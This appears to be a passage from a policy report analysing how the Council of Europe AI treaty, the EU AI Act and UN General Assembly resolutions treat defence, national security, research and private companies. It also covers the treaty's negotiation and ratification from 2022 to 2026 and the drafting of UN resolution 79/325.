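Most earlier drafts excluded AI systems "used for" purposes connected with national defence. The final Article 3(4) instead repeats the wording of the Council of Europe's statute and excludes "matters relating to national defence". This wording covers the subject as a whole rather than particular uses of AI systems, so it could include a defence ministry's research and purchasing as well as its operations. The clause sets no conditions and does not mention international law, although armed forces remain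 bound by the laws of war and by human rights treaties.

The Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty of 2018 covers defence, subject to conditions. The negotiators could probably have agreed a similar arrangement for AI if enough governments had wanted one, although the experts wrote in 2021 as if the organisation's statute required the exclusion of defence. The chair's draft of July 2023 came close to proposing such an arrangement.

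Babická and Giacomin object that Article 3(4) excludes even systems built solely for military purposes. Military technology is often put to civilian use later, sometimes unexpectedly. The treaty would presumably apply once a police force began to use such a system, since this would no longer be a defence matter. By then, however, the army and its suppliers would have made most decisions about training data and design without any duty under the treaty to consider human rights.

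### National security: Article 3(2)

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. A government that uses this exemption doesn't have to tell anyone, though Article 3(1) requires each party to declare how it will deal with private companies, and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty required states to list the categories of files they excluded. Ævarsdóttir notes that the treaty's reporting duty does not extend to the national security exemption either. So other parties may never learn how much a government has exempted.

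A draft explanatory report attached to the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) sets out the exemption's limits. Exempt activities must still comply with the human rights treaties that bind the state. The report lists the European and American conventions on human rights and the two main UN covenants. An activity that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, so far as those treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. It must also respect the country's democratic institutions and processes, as national legislation provides for them.

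This adds little for France or Poland, because the European Convention on Human Rights already imposes these tests and the European Court of Human Rights applies them. The same words may require less of a country outside Europe. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but not the American Convention on Human Rights or the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. It has also long maintained that the covenant it ratified does not bind it outside its territory, where much intelligence work takes place. The phrase "applicable international law" therefore sets different standards for different parties.

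The exemption also covers private contractors. A company working under contract for a public authority normally has to meet the same standards as the authority, but the drafters wrote that the exemption applies "regardless of the type of entities" carrying out the activity. A company that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service is therefore exempt for that work, though the treaty still covers its contract with a hospital. The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view of private companies under EU law in its 2020 ruling.

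The treaty covers ordinary policing. According to the draft explanatory report, quoted by Ævarsdóttir, this includes investigating threats to public security, as long as national security interests "are not at stake". That condition matters in practice because a government can describe the same terrorism inquiry as a criminal investigation or as a matter of national security, and the treaty does not specify who decides.

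### Research: Article 3(3)

Article 3(3) of the treaty excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains a face-recognition system on its own computers would normally be outside the treaty, but the treaty would apply if the laboratory tested the system on passengers in a railway station.

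Two other provisions still apply to research. Article 13 calls on governments to enable supervised environments for testing AI. Article 25 calls on them to share information, where appropriate, about risks and effects that have arisen in research.

The research clause applies to AI systems of any kind, so it excludes from the treaty's scope much of the early work on systems that an army or intelligence service may later adopt. Governments had considered other approaches. In 2021 the experts suggested that it should also be possible to ban research on some systems with unacceptable risks. The December 2023 draft included one proposal to place research expressly within the treaty's scope and another to protect any research that complied with domestic law.

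Babická and Giacomin criticise the final clause because it prevents an early check on whether a new system is compatible with human rights. They also find it unclear how anyone would identify the harmful tests that the treaty does cover. Article 16 partly addresses the first criticism by obliging governments to require testing, where appropriate, before a system's first use. It helps less with a frontier model that a company uses internally for months before release.

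The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

### The case against a blanket exemption

Many of the organisations that watched the talks accepted that intelligence services need some secrecy, but objected to a national security exclusion because human rights treaties already allow for that secrecy. The Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations (CINGO) pointed out in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* that the European Convention on Human Rights names national security as a legitimate reason for restricting several rights. Any such restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some latitude in judging this, known as the margin of appreciation,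 but does not grant blanket exceptions. CINGO therefore wanted the AI treaty to either omit national security, so that national courts could weigh it as they do now, or name it only as a ground for restricting particular rights.

CINGO argued that the European Convention would not make up for the exemption, because the Convention does not bind Mexico, the United States, Canada, Japan or Israel, all of which were taking part in the talks. Unless the AI treaty itself contained the tests of necessity and proportionality, those countries could join without accepting them.

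Others made the same case. In an open letter in March 2024, civil society groups called on negotiators "to unequivocally reject blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. The network of Europe's national human rights institutions, an observer at the talks, warned that surveillance and automated decisions about supposed threats could affect freedom of movement, assembly and expression. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted any exemption to be based on law, necessary and proportionate. Amnesty International objected to the research clause as well.

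Ævarsdóttir turned these criticisms into amendments. Her report for the Assembly's legal affairs committee proposed deleting Article 3(4) and rewriting Article 3(2) to cover both national security and defence. A party could then "restrict the application of the provisions" of the treaty, but only for activities necessary to protect those interests. This was essentially Option C from the December draft, with defence added. She accepted that the statute excludes defence matters, but argued that human rights treaties still apply when military activities interfere with people's rights, and that the organisation's authority over national security has no such limit.

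In the explanatory report, the drafters' main argument for the national security exemption is that the AI treaty creates no new human rights and that national security activities remain subject to existing ones. CINGO countered that if the treaty only adapts existing rights to AI, a government has no good reason to be exempt from it.

Neither argument gives enough weight to the treaty's procedural duties, which are the main obligations an exempt activity avoids. Governments must ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, that affected people can complain, and that authorities assess risks in advance. A human rights court, by contrast, usually reviews a case after the harm has happened. An intelligence service could accept that its surveillance must be proportionate and still have good reason not to tell a suspect that an algorithm had flagged them.

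That is a reason to allow exceptions to some of the treaty's provisions, but it does not justify excluding the whole activity. Secrecy might prevent a service from notifying a suspect, but the service could still test its software for errors or let a security-cleared inspector examine it. The critics therefore had the better legal argument. The stronger argument for the exemption was political, because a treaty intended for countries worldwide had to suit governments with very different legal systems. Ævarsdóttir herself accepted general and flexible wording for that reason. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also stresses that the circumstances of the negotiations affected the treaty's scope. The published drafts do not show whether any particular government would have refused to sign without this exemption.

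Some participants were also unhappy with how the talks ended. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger text on national security, regretted that the negotiations had moved away from the open process that had been planned. According to the Council of Europe's page on its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, the ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. They kept the national security exemption and the defence exclusion.

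### The EU AI Act

The exclusion in the AI Act was originally narrower than it is now. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed leaving out AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and did not mention national security. The member governments added defence and national security in their negotiating position of December 2022, and removed the word "exclusively". The European Parliament kept the Commission's version in its position of June 2023. Parliament and the governments reached a deal that December, ten days before the Council of Europe published its draft with the four options.

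The final Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act is a compromise. It exempts AI systems for military, defence and national security purposes, as the governments wanted, but only where they are marketed or used "exclusively" for those purposes. Like the Council of Europe's explanatory report, it applies regardless of the type of entity carrying out the activity. The similar wording is consistent with the account that the Commission wanted the two texts to agree.

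Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, traces the exclusion to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. That article requires the EU to respect essential state functions, including territorial integrity and national security. EU lawmakers also relied on the treaty's chapter on foreign and security policy to exclude military uses.

Article 4(2) also lists maintaining law and order as an essential state function, yet the AI Act regulates police systems in some detail. The general duty to respect state functions therefore cannot by itself explain why the Act excludes national security. The exclusion rests mainly on the article's next sentence, which makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The Court of Justice's 2020 ruling showed that even this sentence does not put everything a government calls national security beyond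 EU law.

Recital 24, the part of the AI Act's preamble that explains the exclusion, has rules for systems that change use as well as for those sold to both kinds of customer:

- If an organisation takes a military or national security system and uses it for something else, even temporarily, the Act begins to apply. The organisation making the new use must ensure that the system complies, unless it already does.
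- If an army or intelligence service adopts a civilian system, that use falls outside the Act, whether or not it modifies the system.

The exclusion depends on how a system is being used at the time, as with aircraft under the Chicago Convention. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves, so the courts may have to decide how far these rules follow from the article.

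In practice, the Act can still affect armed forces despite the exclusion. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns that such exclusions are porous at best for dual-use technology, partly because civilian rules shape the market. A company that sells to both civilian and military customers may design its products around the civilian rules, and an army that buys from it will get products shaped by those rules. The paper treats this as a possible problem for defence, but it could be an advantage for anyone worried about militaries using badly tested AI.

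### One border system under both texts

Suppose a border agency in an EU country that has joined the Council of Europe treaty buys software from a private company. The software gives each arriving traveller a risk score from 0 to 100, and officers question anyone who scores above 70. The country's intelligence service runs the same software on the same passenger records to look for foreign agents.

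The border agency's own use falls under both texts. The treaty applies because the agency is a public authority, and the drafters mention border control among the uses that could affect human rights. Travellers should have an effective way to complain and enough information to contest a decision that relied substantially on the system. The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it assesses the security or migration risk of people entering a country. The company must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it.

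Neither the treaty nor the Act requires the intelligence service to do any of this. Its search for foreign agents is a national security activity under Article 3(2) of the treaty and a use exclusively for national security under Article 2(3) of the Act. The European Convention on Human Rights and national law still apply. The service benefits indirectly from the Act because the company had to make the product comply before selling it to the border agency.

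The case is harder when the service sends information back. Say it enters a secret alert that raises a traveller's score from 40 to 95, and a border officer refuses entry. If the traveller asks why, the government could argue that under the treaty the refusal was "related to" national security, and that it owes no explanation beyond what other human rights law requires. The traveller could reply that the rest of the score, and the agency's decision to rely on it, are still covered by the treaty, because the drafters wrote that the exemption applies only insofar as an activity concerns national security.

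The government would find that argument harder to make under the AI Act. The agency uses the system mainly for ordinary migration control, so it can hardly say the use is exclusively for national security. The traveller could also take the dispute to a national court, which can refer questions about the Act to the EU's Court of Justice. The AI treaty has no court of its own. Its conference of the parties can help governments reach a friendly settlement but does not hear the traveller's case.

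The outcome changes again if the intelligence service had the software built for itself and lent it to the border agency for a busy summer. The treaty would cover the agency's use from the first day, but the service's earlier development work would stay exempt. Under the AI Act, even a temporary loan would bring the system into scope, and the agency would have to make sure the system complied. That would require knowing what data the developers had used and how they had tested the system, but the service could withhold this information on national security grounds.

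## Private companies under the Council of Europe treaty, and its ratification, 2022 to 2026

The border agency in that example had to follow the Council of Europe treaty because it was a public authority. If an airline bought the same software to screen passengers for its own purposes, its duties would depend on how its government had chosen to deal with private companies, a choice Article 3(1) gives governments. Disagreement over this choice stalled the talks in January 2024, and the compromise was meant to persuade countries outside Europe to join. By late October 2026, only the European Union had ratified the treaty.

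### What Article 3(1) requires

Under the first part of Article 3(1), each party "shall apply" the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The drafters understood both terms broadly, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. A public authority can be a city council, a supranational body or a private person exercising official powers. A company working under a contract with an authority, for example, acts on that authority's behalf.

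The second part covers all other private actors. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from these actors' AI activities, in keeping with the treaty's object and purpose. It must also file a declaration on whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain most of the treaty's substance, including privacy, non-discrimination, complaints and risk assessment.

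Article 3(1) of the Council of Europe treaty gives each government a binding duty in respect of companies, whichever option it picks. Commentators often call this arrangement an "opt-in", but the term is imprecise, because a true opt-in would impose no such duty on a government that did nothing. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on seven interviews, mostly with people who took part in the talks, is among the works that use the term. Article 24 also requires each government to report to the other parties, within two years of joining, on what it has done about both the public and the private sector.

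The name has remained in use because the second option requires so little. The drafters wrote that it does not necessarily require new legislation and that voluntary measures can count. Babická and Giacomin complain in Opinio Juris that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report makes clear what "other appropriate measures" are. A government could cite its companies' own safety pledges as compliance, and other parties would have no court in which to challenge that claim.

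Governments may also amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expected governments that chose other measures to develop their approach as they learned to regulate the private sector. But the clause does not prevent a government from switching from full application to the looser option.

### The argument over companies

The European Commission received authority to negotiate in November 2022. Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that it had deliberately slowed the talks until then because the AI Act was still at a critical stage. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023.

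The United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only on the public use of AI. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden was relying on executive orders, which could direct federal agencies and set terms for their contractors but could not regulate companies in general. American negotiators therefore proposed to leave companies out of the treaty unless a government chose to include them. The European Commission wanted an "opt-out", under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted itself. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the Commission cited the need to protect human rights in the private sector.

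The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 offered three versions of the clause. Option A covered everyone's activities without distinction. Option B covered public authorities and those acting for them, and had each party take "appropriate steps" on other private entities. Option C covered everyone in principle but let governments address the risks from private entities "progressively". The final text has Option B's division and a duty to address risks that resembles Option C's, without the word "progressively".

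None of the three versions left companies out altogether, but the United States kept pushing to exclude them. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that an American-led effort to limit the treaty to public bodies produced a stalemate at the plenary meeting of 23 to 26 January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign. Of these, only the United Kingdom had a vote, as a member of the Council of Europe. The other four were observers, so refusing to sign was the strongest threat they could make.

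On 24 January, during the meeting, three American trade associations wrote to the Secretary of State, urging the government to keep resisting any binding standards for private industry. SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) argued that US lawmakers were still debating AI rules, that leading companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, and that the EU had singled out American firms in earlier technology laws. The letter discusses only commercial regulation, not defence or national security.

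Individual companies were much less active. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, among others, but Hoxtell found that private sector attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. By then companies could see that the treaty would set principles for governments to interpret and would not impose duties directly on businesses. American firms expected no new rules as a result, and European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

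Campaigners wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) that governments had shut civil society out of the drafting group. In March 2024, AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) warned that leaving companies out would give them "a blank check". More than 90 organisations backed the letter, according to Müller's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI* (2024). The signatories included EUROMIL, a federation of European soldiers' associations and trade unions.

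Some official bodies agreed with them. The EU's data protection supervisor had supported the treaty from the beginning (EDPS, 2024), but CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that by the last round of talks it was worried the treaty had strayed from its purpose. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole". It still approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024, and asked member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratified it.

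### Wide membership or wide coverage

The final clause is closer to the American position than to the European one, but the Commission won a requirement that each government declare what it will do about companies. Otherwise, a government could have left companies out without saying so.

Several EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, had been willing to compromise on covering private companies because they thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They were also giving up little at home, since the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty said. Squire Patton Boggs (2024), another law firm, adds that European countries wanted US support because the leading AI companies are based in the United States. If the United States had refused to join, even a treaty that covered companies in full would not have bound it.

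Critics answer that a government's membership means little if voluntary measures are enough to satisfy the treaty. Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiating documents and concluded that the level of protection fell during the talks. The case for the compromise therefore depends on whether countries that joined because of it then accepted obligations they would otherwise have refused.

The positions were reversed on national security. According to two of Hoxtell's interviewees, one from a government and one from a campaign group, American officials wanted the treaty to cover it so that states with poor human rights records, such as China, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. This contradicts what campaigners suspected at the time. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree, and the United States eventually gave way. The treaty therefore gave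 each of the two strongest negotiators the exception that its constitutional arrangements seemed to require.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

Twenty states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe treaty by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Nine of those states signed with the EU on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026.

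| Group | Could sign | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Non-members that took part in the talks | 11 | 5 | 0 |

The 27 EU countries are missing from the table because the EU signed for them. The four other Council of Europe members that have not signed are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. If the remaining four ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

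### How the EU joined

The Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU conclude the treaty. Article 1 of the proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), approves the treaty on the EU's behalf, and Article 2 approves the declarations to be filed with it. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

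The EU joined without its member governments because it considers that only the EU may make treaties on this subject. That has slowed the treaty's entry into force. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, and any three of them could have supplied the required member-state ratifications. Those ratifications must now come from the other 19 members.

EU governments might still join the treaty individually. According to the proposal's recitals, published by EU Monitor, the EU should seek 27 votes in the conference of the parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. But the conference will adopt its rules of procedure only after the treaty enters into force, so the dispute over votes will probably be settled too late for EU countries to help reach the first five ratifications.

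### The declarations so far

Three parties or signatories have declared how they will deal with private companies:

- **Norway**, when it signed in September 2024, chose to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- **Ukraine**, when it signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures". Its declaration repeats the treaty's wording and does not name any measures. Ukraine also declared that the treaty will not apply to territory under Russian occupation until it regains control there.
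- **The EU**, when it ratified, chose to apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act, and added that other EU laws may contribute.

The EU's choice was expected, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) had included a declaration on private actors the previous July. The declaration covers companies that put AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. The EU will carry out this commitment through the AI Act, so the Act's exclusion of systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes will also apply.

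The other 18 signatories have filed nothing on companies, and they do not have to until they ratify. The United States and the United Kingdom, whose objections shaped the clause, have therefore never had to state formally which option they would choose.

No declaration mentions national security, but we can't infer from this how governments will use that exemption, because Article 3(2) does not require a declaration. The treaty also bars all reservations except one that lets federal states limit their obligations in areas governed by their regions. A government with doubts about covering its intelligence services therefore cannot enter a reservation on that point and does not need to make a declaration.

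### Did flexibility bring countries in?

All five countries that reportedly threatened to stay out have signed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan in February 2025. This supports the claim that the flexible clause secured their participation, although a threat made during a negotiation is weak evidence of what a government would have done.

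None of the five has ratified. A signature obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but does not bind it to the treaty's rules. A government participant told Hoxtell that American ratification was highly unlikely under President Trump. Trump has also rescinded the Biden order on AI that had guided the American negotiators. Only the EU has consented to be bound once the treaty enters into force, and it already wanted wider coverage of companies and has chosen that coverage for itself.

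Loosening the scope clause has done less to attract countries that had made no threats. Of the other seven non-members in the talks, only Uruguay has signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. The scope clause may never have been their reason for staying out.

Two years is a short time to judge a treaty. The United States took nearly five years to ratify the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which opened in 2001 and later attracted members on several continents. Hoxtell expects the AI treaty to reach five ratifications and reports interest from countries including Brazil, Ghana and South Korea. But states that took no part in the talks can join only after the treaty is in force, and their invitation needs the unanimous consent of its parties. So far the concession on companies has attracted signatures, but it weakens the obligations of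 every government that ratifies.

### One developer, several sets of rules

Frontier models come from private companies, some of which also supply defence ministries. Suppose a developer trains one model in a country that has ratified the treaty and chosen "other appropriate measures", and then sells access to four customers:

- A welfare office uses the model to assess claims. The treaty applies in full, to the office and to the company's work on its behalf.
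- A bank uses it to judge borrowers. The government must address the risks, but it may be able to rely on a voluntary code.
- The defence ministry uses it to plan operations. The treaty does not apply.
- An intelligence service uses it to search intercepted messages. The government may exempt this work.

The treaty normally applies its strictest rules to a company working for a public authority but, oddly, applies none when that authority is the defence ministry.

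The private-sector choice matters most for the company's training, testing and security work, on which all four customers depend. Research on systems that are not yet available is mostly outside the treaty. But the drafters wrote that once systems are available for use, they should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development". Releasing a model for civilian use can therefore bring the earlier work on it under the treaty, and an army that later buys the same model would benefit from any testing the treaty required.

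The amount of testing required depends on the government's declaration. If the government applies Chapters II to VI to companies, it must require them to record risks and, where appropriate, test systems before first use. If it chooses other measures, the company may have to do no more than it has already promised. The welfare contract might lead to some further testing, since the treaty covers public procurement, but a developer could satisfy that customer by testing the model only for welfare decisions. A developer that sold only to armed forces would never come under the private-sector clause.

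For now the example is hypothetical almost everywhere. The United States, the largest producer of notable AI models, has signed but not ratified the treaty. American developers that sell in the EU must comply with the AI Act with or without the treaty. China, the second-largest producer, took no part in the negotiations.

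## How UN resolutions on AI came to be limited to non-military uses, 2024 to 2026

China took no part in the Council of Europe talks, but it negotiates with the United States and 191 other members in the UN General Assembly. In 2024 and 2025 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, four texts on AI that exclude its military uses. This exclusion was little more than a definition in the first two texts, but in the last, resolution 79/325 of August 2025, it restricts what a scientific panel may study and what governments may discuss at a yearly meeting.

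### The American and Chinese resolutions

The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. It was the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, and more than 120 other countries backed it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a UN News report reprinted by Global Issues. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. Its preamble defines these, for the purposes of the resolution, as "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain".

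That definition narrows the rest of the text. The Assembly called on governments and others to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Read with the preamble, this call does not cover military systems, even though human rights law can bind armies.

American officials presented the limit as a decision to discuss non-military uses first. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador to the UN, hoped that the talks would be a model for later talks on "peace and security and responsible military use of AI autonomy". Talks on military AI did follow, but mostly among disarmament diplomats in the First Committee and at separate conferences.

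China led resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It concerns helping developing countries build and use AI, and it too applies only to the non-military domain. Within four months, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had each led a resolution with this limit, and neither had forced a vote on the other's.

Limiting the resolutions to non-military uses had very little practical effect at this stage. Neither resolution created a new body, and both contain recommendations, which governments may ignore. A government that wanted the Assembly to discuss military AI could propose another resolution.

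### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a statement on international cooperation. One of its annexes, the Global Digital Compact, deals with internet access, data, online safety and AI. In it, governments set out objectives, principles, commitments and actions "in the non-military domain". They also decided to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which resolution 79/325 later set up.

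The non-military limit appears near the start of the Compact and covers the whole document. The passage on the Panel and the Dialogue does not repeat it, so governments could disagree about whether it applied to the two bodies. Some could argue that it did, because the bodies carry out a commitment made in a non-military text. Others could argue that governments had promised a panel to promote scientific understanding of AI, and that the Assembly could decide what the panel would study.

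In the main text of the Pact, outside the annex, leaders committed to keep assessing the risks of military uses of AI, so military AI was not off limits for the UN as a whole.

### Seven versions of one resolution

Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the negotiations on resolution 79/325, which means they ran the meetings and wrote the drafts. The official timetable, the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists a first consultation on 17 January 2025, five readings of the first full draft and three of the next one. Diplomats call the first full draft the "zero draft" and number the revisions Rev 1, Rev 2 and so on.

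A UN resolution has a preamble, which gives background and reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly decides or requests something. The limit to non-military uses in resolution 79/325 is in the preamble.

The earliest texts give little sign of a limit to non-military uses. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which sets out the co-facilitators' main ideas after two rounds of consultation, contains no such limit. It describes a panel that would do horizon-scanning and give early warnings about "rapidly evolving AI technologies", without distinguishing between civilian and military ones.

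The zero draft followed on 19 March. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced the draft's 23 operative paragraphs with comments (ICC, 2025). None of the paragraphs mentions military AI, and the ICC's comments were about other matters, such as intellectual property and places for private-sector scientists. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a project that follows digital policy talks, mentions no military limit either.

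Rev 1 came out on 15 May. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the draft's new features in some detail, including a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year, and again mentions no limit to non-military uses. This is weak evidence that Rev 1 had no such limit, because CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* also leaves out the military wording, which the co-facilitators had widened in that draft.

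In the opening paragraph of Rev 2, the UN General Assembly draft of 4 June, the co-facilitators recalled the Compact and described its actions as ones "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". They also recalled that the Assembly had decided in the Compact to establish the Panel and the Dialogue.

Three weeks later, the next UN General Assembly draft, Rev 3, moved the limit. According to its preamble, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and does not deal with the "development or use" of AI for military ends.

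The drafters rewrote the passage again for Rev 4, the UN General Assembly draft of 17 July. It says that the resolution, "as well as the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The General Assembly adopted the same wording on 26 August, except that "this resolution" became "the present resolution".

The drafts also changed in what they expected governments to agree on before the Compact's review, which is due in the Assembly's 82nd session:

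| Version (2025) | What the military limit covers | Planned agreement on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | No limit | None; non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | No limit in the operative paragraphs | None; a co-chairs' summary |
| Rev 1, 15 May | None reported | A declaration adopted by the Assembly |
| Rev 2, 4 June | The Compact | A chapter in the Compact's review |
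| Rev 3, 24 June | The resolution | A separate resolution |
| Rev 4, 17 July | The resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue | A declaration negotiated by governments |
| Adopted text, 26 August | The resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue | "Common understandings" reached in consultations |

The limit on the resolution itself first appeared in the same draft as the plan for a separate resolution on AI governance. Governments that expected to negotiate that separate resolution would have had a reason to settle beforehand that it could not affect their armed forces. But the timing is the only evidence for this motive, and the drafts include no explanation.

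### What each change did

Suppose the Panel wanted to publish a brief on AI models that find weaknesses in software. A bank's security staff, a criminal gang and an army's cyber unit could all use such a model.

Under Rev 2, the Panel's members could have argued that they were free to cover all three users. The limit applied to the aims of the Compact, and the draft gave the Panel the broader task of assessing the "opportunities, risks, and impacts" of AI.

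That argument would have been harder to make under Rev 3, though still possible. The resolution did not deal with military AI, but it set up an independent panel that could choose the topics of its briefs. If the evidence about software weaknesses came partly from military operations, the panel's members could have said they were following the science. The verb "focuses on" would have helped them, since focusing on one subject does not rule out covering others.

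Rev 4 closed that route by limiting the activities of both bodies. The Panel can still describe what the model can do, how a bank might defend itself and how criminals have used such tools, but it cannot assess the army unit's use of the model.

The co-facilitators also dropped the words "development or use" in Rev 4. This widened the exclusion in one respect, because it now covers any aspect of AI for military purposes, including testing, purchase and export. But it also made the boundary less clear. Rev 3 had linked development to military purposes, so a reader could infer that developing a general-purpose model for civilian customers was within scope. The adopted text gives less support for that inference.

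### Terms without definitions

In the preamble, "military purposes" refers to what a system is used for, but "non-military domain" could also refer to who uses it. The resolution defines neither phrase, so it is unclear whether the Panel could examine an army hospital's diagnostic software, which belongs to the armed forces but has a medical purpose.

Resolution 79/325 does not mention national security, unlike the Council of Europe treaty and the EU's AI Act, which both make exceptions for intelligence services. The Panel may therefore study how a domestic intelligence agency uses AI to monitor a population. It is less clear whether the Panel may study agencies that intercept foreign communications, because governments organise them differently. In the United States, the National Security Agency belongs to the Department of Defense, while its British counterpart, GCHQ, answers to the Foreign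 Secretary. If the Panel classified agencies as military or non-military by where they sit in government, it would have to treat these two differently even though they do much the same work.

The limit applies to two UN bodies, not to states. Governments can raise military AI anywhere else, and UN officials can speak about it. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) recalls an interview in which Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, called for responsibility in the military use of AI.

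### Who asked for the limit

The published documents do not show which government proposed the military limit or which asked for it to cover the Panel and the Dialogue. The negotiations took place in informal meetings, and the drafts do not attribute wording to delegations. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and Denmark spoke for the EU. Neither statement, as summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, mentioned the military limit. Iraq stressed help with building AI capacity, and Denmark stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

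There is some indirect evidence of how contentious the limit was. In a letter of 17 July, the two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), placed Rev 4 under a "silence procedure", meaning that the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A fifth revision appeared on 1 August (United Nations, *Letter from the President of the General Assembly*, 2025), which suggests that a delegation did object. In this last round, the planned declaration on AI governance became a set of "common understandings", but the military wording barely changed, so if any government objected to the military limit in July, it did not succeed in removing it.

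The limit probably had wide support from the beginning. The United States and China had both written it into their resolutions, and every member had accepted it in the Compact. Governments that wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons also had little reason to oppose it, because they were pursuing those rules in disarmament forums and might not have wanted a general AI discussion to distract from that effort.

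### The objection about dual-use systems

Civil society groups did not expect the limit to non-military uses. In April 2025, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter from seven organisations and three academics and researchers, commented at length on the zero draft. The signatories worried about government control of the Panel and the lack of any reference to uses such as predictive policing. They also wanted the mandates of both bodies to rest on international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). Including humanitarian law would have made most sense if the two bodies could discuss war.

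By 17 June the phrase was in the draft. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), Global Partners Digital (GPD), a digital rights organisation and one of the April signatories, objected that the preamble "now limits" the two bodies to non-military applications. It warned that this risked excluding "many dual-use AI systems that carry clear human rights implications".

In Rev 2, the non-military limit described only the Compact, but GPD, commenting on that draft, read it as already restricting the Panel and the Dialogue. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* presents the explicit non-military clarification as an addition in Rev 3. Both followed the talks closely, so their disagreement over Rev 2 shows how ambiguous it was. That ambiguity would have given a cautious government good reason to seek firmer language.

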